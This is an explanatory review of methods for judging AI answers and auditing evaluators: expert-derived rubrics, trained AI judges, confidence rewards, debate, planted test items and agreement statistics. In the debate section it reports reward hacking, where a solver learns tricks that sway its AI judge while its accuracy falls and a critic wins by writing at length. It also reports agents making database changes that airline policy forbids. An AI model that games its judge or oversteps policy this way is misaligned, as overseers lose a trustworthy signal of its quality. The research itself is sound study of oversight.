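Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) try to write standards that a judge can apply to answers no expert has seen. In their method, developed at Forum AI and described in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, senior experts first examine AI answers and explain how they judge them. Interviewers ask about particular cues and what would have changed the expert's mind, much as researchers questioned the neonatal nurses. A small group then drafts standards and revises them until other experts can apply them consistently.

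The researchers first applied this approach to AI systems' answers about the news. The standards sort the sources an answer cites into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and flag state-controlled outlets. Two experts who hadn't written the standards labelled the sources separately, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The researchers repeatedly revised the AI judge, a combination of language-model calls and ordinary code, to match about 230 of these labels. They then tested it on about 150 new ones.

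| What the experts judged | Agreement between experts (Krippendorff's α) | Judge's match with the settled labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State control | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Political neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Krippendorff's α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. F1 also has a maximum of 1, and combines how often the judge's labels are right with the share of relevant cases it finds. The two columns use different scales, so they don't show that the judge agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Agreement on political lean fell just short of the researchers' minimum of 0.67.

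Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to write rubrics without expert help. On a scale where 0 is chance, the expert-guided judge scored 0.79 for identifying bad sources, while the agents scored 0.03 and 0.30. The researchers conclude that a capable model can't make up for a lack of expert guidance. But the comparison is unfair to the agents, because the experts had defined what counted as a bad source and the agents never saw the definition. An agent that considered some commercial sites reliable would lose points for disagreeing with the experts. Giving the agents the definition in a single paragraph would show how much the remaining guidance adds. Even the guided judge's ratings of the sourcing in whole answers correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' ratings.

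These results cover sourcing and neutrality, while the researchers' work on factual accuracy is at an earlier stage. They accept that expert consensus "is not the same as objective truth" and that a different panel might set different standards. They suggest that intelligence analysis may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for real expertise, and they cite Shanteau in support of expert judgement, although Shanteau listed intelligence analysts among the experts who performed poorly.

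An AI judge could still outperform the experts it copies by applying their standard more consistently, as Goldberg's statistical models of clinicians did. But it would need a better standard to correct an error that the experts make every time.

### Learning to judge from known answers

If developers know the right verdict, they can reward a judge for accuracy instead of agreement. For example, they might give the judge one correct and one incorrect solution to a maths question. The judge reasons about both and chooses one, earning 1 point for choosing the correct solution and 0 for the incorrect one. Over many rounds, reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that earned points more common. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, nobody has to write examples of good reasoning.

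Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges this way at Meta in *J1*, and also converted questions without checkable answers into tasks with known verdicts. One way to do this is to have a model answer both the original question and an altered version. If a user asks for a cheap week in Lisbon, the model can write one plan for that request and another for a luxury week. The luxury plan is the worse answer to the original question, so developers know the right verdict without grading the plans.

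The J1 judges were rewarded for correct verdicts, and from that they learned to list what a good answer needs, write their own answer for comparison, and check the original answers again. They outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini and, on some tests, the larger model R1. Both of those models are now old, so these sensible habits are the more lasting result.

These habits may help least on the claims that matter most, because a judge that can't work out the answer will compare the claim with its own wrong answer. Artificial errors can also be unlike real ones. For example, a plan for the wrong budget is much easier to spot than a medical answer that misreads a study. A judge could score very well on pairs with artificial errors and still have learned mainly to notice whether an answer is on topic.

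### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one encourages guessing, because admitting doubt never earns anything. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence too, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence.

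| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 | 0 − 0.6² = −0.36 |
| 95% | 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975 | 0 − 0.95² = −0.9025 |

Raising the reported confidence from 60% to 95% increases the reward by about 0.16 if the answer is right and reduces it by about 0.54 if it is wrong. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports confidence *q*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*p* − *q*)². As with the ordinary Brier score, reporting *q* = *p* gives the best result. The expected reward is then *p*², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the expected reward is 0.36 when it reports 60% and about 0.24 when it reports 95%.

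A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer with 0% confidence avoids any penalty but earns exactly 0, less than the expected score of an honest attempt with any chance of success. With the logarithmic penalty, being wrong on purpose could score better, because an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for other proper scoring rules if the penalty is bounded and small enough relative to the reward for being right.

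They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, using 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA collection. Each question came with eight paragraphs, though the researchers had often removed some of the information needed to answer it. They then tried the model on six other collections, including maths and science questions. The gaps in the table are average differences between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

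| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Confidence gap on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other collections | Confidence gap on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

Without the penalty, training made the model much more accurate, but it reported near-certainty on almost every answer. Its 37-point confidence gap is what a model that was right 63% of the time would get by always reporting 100% confidence. With the penalty, the model was almost as accurate and its confidence became informative. On the other collections, it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 68% of the time, while the model without the penalty did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. But its confidence gap there was seven times as large as on HotpotQA, so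 an organiser would need to measure calibration again for each new kind of question.

Damani and colleagues trained the model to rate its own answers, but the same reward could train a judge to rate its verdicts, so that an organiser could send the doubtful ones to a person. But the reward depends on *c*, which is unknown for an uncheckable claim. If developers use an expert's verdict in place of *c*, they will train the judge to predict how often experts would agree with it. In the earlier example, the judge would learn to be completely sure about wrong answers that cite irrelevant studies.

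### Training a system against its judge

In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), an AI judge replaces the human raters used in RLHF. As with human raters, the system being trained can learn to exploit the judge's errors instead of giving better answers. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent can prevent this. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the ordinary procedure, the judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate procedure, a critic first argued against the solution and was rewarded with the share of votes against it. The same model was trained as both solver and critic.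 The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a third procedure that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Procedure | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. That gain is only 2 points, and the analysis overstates its certainty by treating several solutions to the same problem as independent. More importantly, with the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising later in training while its accuracy fell. Developers who don't know the right answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training then.

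The solver had learned ways of presenting its work that influenced the judge regardless of the mathematics. The most common one appeared in nearly all its solutions by 60% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks that exploit a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skills do, because the judge may make the same errors on every problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some.

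Part of debate's advantage could come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, which would delay reward hacking even if the critic did nothing useful. Slow training is probably not the whole explanation, because matches between earlier and later versions of the solver and critic suggest that both had mostly stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training. Running the ordinary procedure at the same slower rate would test this more directly.

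The experiment is also a recent example of weak-to-strong generalisation. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the new problems, and the solver started slightly below that, but training on the judge's verdicts raised the solver's accuracy to 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. The solver could surpass the judge because it was a larger model with more potential. With a weaker version of the judge, reward hacking happened faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy.

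### Keeping the critic honest

A critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues' critic won almost every debate by writing at length. They think this kind of exploitation will happen unless developers restrict the debaters, so they limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. The limit worked, but it can also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

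Instructions had much less effect than rewards. The researchers told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, so it learned to attack almost everything. Rewards also outweighed instructions, this time helpfully, when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. The solver learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This was a mild test, because an instruction is probably much easier to override than a tendency to deceive learned in training.

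Critics also exploited a weaker judge in experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026). According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Wells and colleagues used easier maths problems, most of which their model could already solve, and set a short limit on the model's reasoning. The two sets of experiments differed in too many ways to show what protected Kenton and colleagues' judge.

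The outcome in Wells and colleagues' experiments might be acceptable to a developer who only wants a better solver and will discard the judge afterwards, but it is a serious problem for anyone who uses the judge's verdicts to decide whether an answer is safe to act on.

A critic can recognise errors without being able to convince the judge of them. Kenton and colleagues trained one model on known answers to say whether a solution was right, and it became reasonably accurate. They rewarded another for persuading the fixed judge of the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

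Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate improved a judge's verdicts on code and logic problems only if the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and further replies made no difference. An organiser could test whether a critic is better than the judge before running a debate, but the test requires problems with known answers.

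In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had already found that training debaters raised a judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on questions about stories. Carro and colleagues, however, only instructed their debaters to treat winning as the main objective, and debate made some of their AI judges less accurate.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds that even slightly unreliable feedback from a judge can do disproportionate damage to what a system learns through debate, and that having debaters compete can be worse than having them cooperate. Developers have explored cooperation much less than competition, and it is risky if both debaters would benefit from misleading the judge.

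All of these debate experiments used questions with known answers. A computer can check solutions to maths, code and logic problems, and readers can answer most questions about a story's plot from the text. Kenton and colleagues came closest to the conditions for an uncheckable claim by keeping the answers out of training, but the judge could still follow a calculation step by step. They warn that judges may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one on subjective questions.

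### How closely do AI judges match experts?

Williams and colleagues compared five AI judges with six clinicians on answers to questions from Rwandan community health workers. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* describes the clinicians as senior doctors with at least three years' experience, recruited through a district hospital. Both groups rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as whether an answer left out important information. The researchers counted an AI judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs.

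The best single judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, met this standard on 4 of the 11 criteria, and a weighted combination of three judges met it on 5. GPT-5 was usually harsher than the clinicians and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually more lenient, so a developer could make the same medical system look better or worse by changing the judge.

The AI judges agreed with each other more than they agreed with the clinicians. On Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of AI judges averaged 0.53, pairs of clinicians 0.32, and mixed pairs 0.22. An organiser who had only the AI ratings could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy. None of the AI judges found any demographic bias in about 3,000 answers, although the clinicians thought there was some.

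The clinicians were an imperfect standard too. They were far more likely than the AI judges to favour answers written by people, and if those answers weren't better, a judge that matched the clinicians exactly would have copied a bias. Claude and Gemini favoured long answers much more strongly than the clinicians did.

Williams and colleagues gave the judges simple instructions and no special training, so their results don't show the best that AI judges can do. The five models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The form of the rubric also seems to matter. HealthBench reported that GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 of its criteria, using the detailed yes-or-no criteria that clinicians had written for each case. Williams and colleagues' judges, by contrast, had to decide for themselves what "important information" meant in a Rwandan clinic.

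AI judges have agreed more closely with experts on narrower medical tasks. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, the best judge of clinical summaries scored 0.82 for agreement with human evaluators, where 1 is perfect. General reasoning models did better than models trained specifically for the task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* found close agreement with physicians on answers to patients' questions about their procedures. It recommends using the judge to find doubtful or risky cases for people to review, rather than as a replacement for physicians.

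An AI judge can also miss errors because it looks at the wrong evidence. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) studied AI agents that handled 2,160 simulated requests from airline and retail customers. In one case, an agent cancelled a reservation at the customer's request, although the airline's policy didn't allow it. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the AI judge passed it.

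When Im ran the judge twice on the same conversations, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which checks the final state of the database, on only 56.2% of requests. Two people independently labelled 120 of the cases, and their labels showed that in 11 of them an agent had changed the database when it shouldn't have. The judge passed at least 10 of those 11.

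A simple rule caught all 11 by comparing whether the database should have changed with whether it did. The rule had an advantage over the judge because the benchmark supplied whether the database should have changed. A company running a real service would have to work that out from its policy for each request, which may be difficult. Giving the original judge the policy document made no real difference. The strongest judge Im tested passed 6 of the 11 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also marked as failures most of the requests that the agents had handled correctly.

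## How can evaluators be audited with planted known answers?

Im used a benchmark that supplied the correct result for each request, and so discovered that an AI judge was passing unauthorised changes. Organisers have no such record for everyday work, but they can create a partial one by planting known-answer items among the claims that evaluators judge. For example, an organiser might take a sound medical answer, change the dose, and put it in the queue with the real ones. If evaluators can't tell which items are tests, their verdicts on these items show how well they work when nobody seems to be checking.

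Planted items are very good at exposing evaluators who aren't trying. The contractor who told 404 Media that they sometimes chose between answers at random would be hard to spot in ordinary data. But someone who always guesses has only about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more of 20 planted pairs right. Organisers can also use planted items to estimate how often a conscientious evaluator is wrong, give her feedback, and decide how heavily to weight her verdicts.

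Evaluators who recognise a test will take more care over it, so planted items have to look like ordinary work. Repeated items, odd formatting and unusually blatant errors can give a test away. Telling an evaluator that she missed a planted error also reveals the item to her and to any colleague she talks to, so an organiser who gives feedback needs a steady supply of new items.

### What a clean record proves

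Suppose an evaluator catches all 60 errors that an organiser has planted. If her miss rate for such errors is *m*, her chance of catching all 60 is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. This falls to 5% when *m* is 4.9%, so the organiser can be 95% confident that her miss rate is no higher than about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of planted errors gives nearly the same upper limit.

| Planted errors | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
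|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

The bound applies only to errors like the planted ones. Someone who catches 60 wrong doses may still miss most misread studies, so the organiser cannot use the bound on its own to estimate how many bad claims of all kinds are getting through.

To estimate that, she has to plant sound items as well as flawed ones. If an evaluator rejects a share *h* of the planted flawed items, a share *f* of the planted sound ones, and a share *R* of ordinary claims, the share of ordinary claims that are flawed is

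(*R* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Suppose an evaluator rejects 80% of the planted flawed items, 10% of the planted sound ones, and 240 of 1,000 ordinary claims. The estimated share of ordinary claims that are flawed is then (24 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 20%, or 200 claims. She would have caught 160 of them and approved 40, so about 5% of the 760 claims she approved would be flawed.

But if real errors are subtler than the planted ones, and she catches only half of them, the same 240 rejections imply 350 flawed claims. She would then have approved 175 of them, or 23% of everything she approved. Her verdicts are identical in both cases, so planting more errors of the same kind won't show the organiser which is true. The organiser would have to fully check some of the approved claims.

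### False weapons in real luggage

Many airports test their baggage screeners with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots the weapon learns immediately that it was a test. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get hardly any feedback. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

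People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and security officers show the effect too.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* attributes the higher miss rate among screeners who rarely see a weapon to a shift in how they respond, not a loss of ability. These screeners become more willing to let bags through, so they also stop fewer harmless bags, while their *d′*, which measures how well they distinguish bags with weapons from harmless ones, can stay the same.

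An auditor who puts weapons in half the bags during a special test session will therefore overestimate how many weapons screeners catch on an ordinary day. Mixing projected images of weapons into normal work largely avoids this mistake, because screeners then apply the same threshold to real and false weapons. But the false weapons also mean that screeners see weapons more often, which may keep them alert. The measured miss rate would then be right for an airport that uses projection but too low for one that doesn't.

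It is less clear that planting targets makes people better at finding rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports testing seven ways to reduce misses, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over screening images twice. An organiser who can afford a second evaluator for every claim might therefore gain more from the second evaluator than from planted items, but would still need planted items to find out what both evaluators miss.

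Projected weapons also have to look real. If a knife looks slightly pasted on, screeners may learn to spot the signs of editing, and their scores will rise even if they get no better at finding real knives.

### False cases and false suspects

In a *blind proficiency test*, a forensic laboratory's quality manager prepares a complete fake case, with fingerprints whose source she knows, and submits it as if it came from the police. The examiner has no reason to treat it differently from real work, so the test is a better guide to everyday accuracy than an announced one. The manager can also check the examiner's answer against the known source, which she can't do in real casework.

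Blind tests are slow to produce precise results, though. A false case needs believable paperwork and police cooperation, and the manager has to keep the false prints out of real investigations. A laboratory that planted five cases a month, each with one chance to make a mistake, would need a year to reach 60 and five years to reach 299. Even then, the result would apply to the laboratory as a whole, and each examiner would have seen only a few of the cases.

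The *filler-control method* can reveal errors during real casework. The examiner compares the crime-scene print with the suspect's print and several "fillers" from people known to be innocent, rather than with the suspect's print alone. She doesn't know which is which, so details such as a confession can't bias her towards the suspect. If she says that a filler matches, her mistake is known at once.

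Supporters of the method hoped this feedback would also make examiners less overconfident. Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, tested this on 347 students who had watched a short training video. Each student judged eight sets of fingerprints, using either the standard method or a line-up of one suspect's print and three fillers. The suspect's print was a true match in half the sets.

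| Student's decision | Standard, suspect matches | Standard, suspect innocent | Fillers, suspect matches | Fillers, suspect innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect's print matches | 67.7% | 35.7% | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| A filler matches | – | – | 40.8% | 60.1% |
| No print matches | 32.3% | 64.3% | 20.7% | 26.7% |

The fillers protected innocent suspects by drawing many of the mistaken matches away from them. When students said that the suspect's print matched, they were right about 74% of the time with fillers and 65% without. But the fillers made evidence in a suspect's favour less reliable. When students said that nothing matched, they were right only 56% of the time with fillers, compared with 67% without.

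Students who saw fillers were also more overconfident when they declared a match, even though they picked a filler in about four of the eight sets and were told so each time. Rath and colleagues think the harder task may have outweighed any benefit from feedback. A group that saw fillers but got no feedback would help separate the two effects. A programming error also made the instructions for rating confidence slightly different between the groups. However, a second experiment with forensic science students again found more overconfidence with fillers. Neither experiment tested working examiners, who would presumably choose fillers much less often.

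Fillers can also give a misleading estimate of how often innocent suspects are matched. In the sets with an innocent suspect, students chose each filler about 20% of the time on average, but the suspect 13% of the time. Perhaps the fillers looked more like the crime-scene prints. An auditor who assumed that suspects and fillers were equally likely to be chosen would have overestimated the rate of false matches to innocent suspects by about half.

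### Weighting experts by their record

Planted answers can also help an organiser decide whose opinion should count most. Suppose one evaluator is right on 90% of known-answer items and two colleagues are each right on 60%. The first says a new claim is true and the other two say it is false. If true and false were equally likely beforehand and the three judge independently, the odds that the claim is true are (0.9/0.1) ÷ (0.6/0.4)² = 4 to 1, even though a majority vote would call it false.

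Roger Cooke's *classical model* applies this idea to experts who estimate quantities, such as the chance of an eruption or how much disease contaminated food causes. The experts also answer *seed questions* from their own field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert usually gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

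These numbers divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert's uncertainty is realistic, the bands should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The organiser compares these expected shares, *p*, with the observed shares, *s*, by adding up *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four bands. She multiplies the total by twice the number of seed questions and looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This gives the expert's *statistical accuracy*, the probability that someone with realistic uncertainty would do at least this badly by chance.

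An expert could score well on statistical accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the model also measures *informativeness*. The organiser chooses a plausible range for each answer and calculates the share *r* of that range that each band covers. Informativeness is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*r*) over the bands, which is higher when the expert concentrates her probability in a small part of the range. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off.

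Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions whose answers could be anywhere from 0 to 100. For simplicity, each expert uses a single range for every question, with a middle value of 50, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | Low and high values | True answers in each band | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 20 and 80 | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 56% |
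| Daniel | 30 and 70 | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 44% |
| Elif | 40 and 60 | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.000001 | 1.15 | 0% |

Elif sounds the most knowledgeable, but the truth fell outside her range 12 times, when it should have done so about twice. Daniel's narrower ranges make up for much of his lower statistical accuracy. But his statistical accuracy depends on the number of questions, because it measures how strong the evidence is against his ranges and doesn't directly measure how far off they are. If he showed the same pattern over 40 questions, it would fall from 0.27 to just under 0.05, and his weight would drop to zero.

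Many real experts resemble Elif. In 33 professional studies after 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had statistical accuracy below 0.05, and about a third were below 0.0001. But 25 of the studies included at least one expert with an acceptable score. Asking experts to identify these people doesn't seem to work, since in the few studies where experts ranked each other, the rankings were negatively correlated with performance.

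Weighting experts by performance gave the best combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, and equal weighting did in 3. This comparison favours performance weighting, because it uses the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. Researchers have therefore set the weights using some seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting still did better, though its statistical accuracy fell.

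Even this test shows only that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. The quantities the organisers want to know are rarely observed before the study ends. A volcanologist might be realistic about the gas released by past eruptions and far too confident about whether the next one will reach a town. One early study found that experts' scores on general almanac questions didn't predict their scores on questions from their own field. Supporters of the model conclude that seed questions must come from the field, but the finding also suggests that scores on one kind of question may not predict scores on another even when the two kinds look more alike.

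Supporters of performance weights also question whether an organiser would ignore a very poor record on relevant questions. This is a reasonable challenge, because equal weighting assumes that the record contains no useful information. The case for performance weights is strongest when the seed questions require the same kind of reasoning as the real ones. People who know the subject have to judge whether they do.

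### The right verdict for the wrong reason

An evaluator can reject an answer that contains a planted error without noticing the error. If she rejects an answer with the wrong dose because she dislikes its tone, she gets credit for a catch but may approve the same dose in a more polished answer. An organiser can avoid giving this false credit by asking for a reason and counting a catch only if the evaluator identifies the planted error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores AI reviewers this way on answers that rely on an out-of-date clause, and counts any objection to a matching correct answer as a false alarm.

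*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) assembled five groups of questions with correct and flawed solutions, covering medicine, science, mathematics, programming and other subjects, and tested AI systems on them. Experts had checked the solutions and described the flaws. The AI systems had to say whether each solution was sound and, if not, what was wrong with it. For some programming items, they instead had to judge an argument about whether a program worked.

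| Task | Evaluator | Verdicts (F1) | Identified the right flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical solutions | Best AI system | 0.94 | 80% |
| Medical solutions | One clinician | 0.55 | 34% |
| Arguments about programs | Best AI system | 0.97 | 77% |
| Arguments about programs | Human experts | 0.89 | 60% |
| Arguments with the right conclusion but faulty reasoning | Best AI system | – | 40% |
| Arguments with the right conclusion but faulty reasoning | Human experts | – | 26% |

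The columns use different measures, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of lucky verdicts. The clinician's F1 of 0.55 is also weaker than it may seem, because calling every medical solution correct would have scored 0.44. The results do show that comparing only verdicts can miss differences between evaluators. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o gave verdicts about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying the flaw. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

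People and AI systems did worst on arguments that had a correct conclusion but bad reasoning. This matters for claims that evaluators cannot check, because an evaluator who already believes the conclusion has little reason to examine the argument closely.

Scoring evaluators' reasons introduces its own errors. Recchia and colleagues used an AI judge to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same flaw, and it may have favoured some ways of phrasing a criticism. Human experts also disagreed about some of the flaws. An evaluator who points out a genuine error that isn't in the answer key could lose credit.

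Even a correct decision with a sensible explanation may not show that the evaluator dealt with the planted error. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), AI systems acted as judges in court cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error. The error reached 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but the AI judges explicitly corrected the lawyer in only 9% of rulings under ordinary instructions, and in 25% when told they had a duty to do so. Some may have checked the argument against the record, while others may have remembered the case from their training data. An organiser who counted only bad rulings couldn't tell these judges apart, and those relying on memory would be no help with a new case.

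### Planting failures that nobody should miss

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, used planted failures to fix AI judges that raised far too many false alarms. It had 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis or stating something false. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second AI judge failed to confirm 94% of about 140,000 flags raised over six months. After a supplier upgraded the model behind one judge, the share of answers passing its factual-accuracy check fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the answers hadn't become worse.

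The team chose a suitable model for each judge and rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear, serious failures counted. For most judges, it also ran the same model up to five times and raised a flag only if every run failed the answer. A judge could keep false alarms low by passing everything, so the team also wrote 570 severe failures that any acceptable judge should catch. It kept these in a separate test set and didn't mix them into live work.

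| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on 2,482 test cases | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were real failures | 24 (0.6%) | 43 (49%) |
| Severe failures caught, by judge | 73% to 100% | 100% |

The fall in false alarms is too large to be due to chance, but the exact figures probably make the new system look better than it is. The team adjusted the judges using the same 2,482 cases on which it reports the results. It also checked all the later flags by hand, but used fixed rules to dismiss some of the earlier ones. Some judges were tested on only a small number of severe failures. Catching 12 of 12, for example, is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%, using a two-sided 95% interval.

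An audit that plants only severe failures also can't measure how many moderate ones the judge misses. Suppose a single run catches 99.9% of severe failures and 80% of moderate ones. If five independent runs all had to flag a failure, the judge would still catch 99.5% of severe failures but only 33% of moderate ones. Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real loss would be smaller, but it would still be unmeasured. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this risk because the flags only help staff decide how to improve the products, while separate systems handle urgent problems. An organisation that used the judges to block dangerous answers would need to plant moderate failures too.

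### How answer keys go wrong

All these audits depend on the organiser's answers being right. The safest method is usually to insert an error into a sound item, because the organiser then knows exactly what is wrong with it. But she has to be sure that the original was sound. For claims that facts can't settle, she may have to rely on the shared verdict of a panel, which researchers often call a "gold standard".

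*Human gold standards are built, not given*, an October 2026 opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it could miss the deadline. If two of three reviewers consider only the rules and the majority vote decides, the answer key will mark the incomplete answer as correct. Whoever runs the scheme has to decide what the chatbot is for before reviewers can produce a useful standard.

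Published research often doesn't explain how evaluators reached their verdicts. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 papers in which people assessed long AI-written texts. Only 46% of the papers reported how much the evaluators agreed, about 30% described how disagreements were resolved, and about half included the evaluators' instructions. Some researchers may have followed good procedures without describing them, but readers can't tell which ones did.

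Mei and colleagues faced the same difficulty. After several weeks of training, their coders agreed with the lead researchers on 81% of yes-or-no questions about the papers, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Most of these questions were only about whether a paper had reported something.

Reviewers may also copy the system that the key is supposed to test. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked online workers to label the themes in conversations about COVID-19 vaccines. Five workers labelled each passage, and a label entered the key if at least three chose it. GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.47 against the key that workers made without seeing its suggestions. When workers saw the suggestions before labelling, GPT-4's score rose to 0.79, although its labels hadn't changed.

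The suggestions made the workers more confident but no faster. They also changed the apparent findings. The label for people who based their decisions on data appeared 4 times in the unassisted key and 19 times in the assisted one. Schroeder and colleagues can't say which key was closer to the truth, because the task was subjective. Specialists might also have resisted the suggestions better. Even so, an organiser who wants an independent test of an AI system should collect people's verdicts before they see its answers.

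Even a few wrong answers in the key can distort an audit of very good evaluators. Suppose 2 out of 100 planted items have the wrong answer, and an evaluator makes one real mistake on a different item. The audit will record three mistakes instead of one. The organiser can find some of these items with little effort by rechecking the ones her best evaluators fail. She will still miss items where the evaluators made the same mistake as the people who wrote the key.

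## How can judgements be scored when no answer is known?

Without a trustworthy answer key, an organiser can still compare evaluators' verdicts with each other, check whether evaluators contradict themselves, or ask them to predict what other people will say. None of these methods measures accuracy directly, so each needs an assumption that connects its results to accuracy.

### Agreement beyond chance

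Two evaluators who each approve 90% of answers will agree on about 82% of them even if they choose at random, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. *Cohen's κ* (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is the share of claims on which they agree, and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each gives each verdict. If these two agree on 91% of answers, κ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

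Kappa doesn't correct for shared mistakes. Suppose two groups of five raters judge a set of claims, half of which are true, and every rater is right 70% of the time. In one group the raters make their mistakes independently, while in the other they share a misconception and always give the same verdict.

| Group | How often two raters agree | κ | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 58% | 0.16 | 84% |
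| Shared misconception | 100% | 1 | 70% |

An organiser who chose the group with the higher κ would get the worse verdicts. But low agreement isn't a good sign either, since raters who were guessing would have a κ of about 0. Frame-of-reference training can also raise κ by teaching raters to make the same mistakes.

### How many raters are enough?

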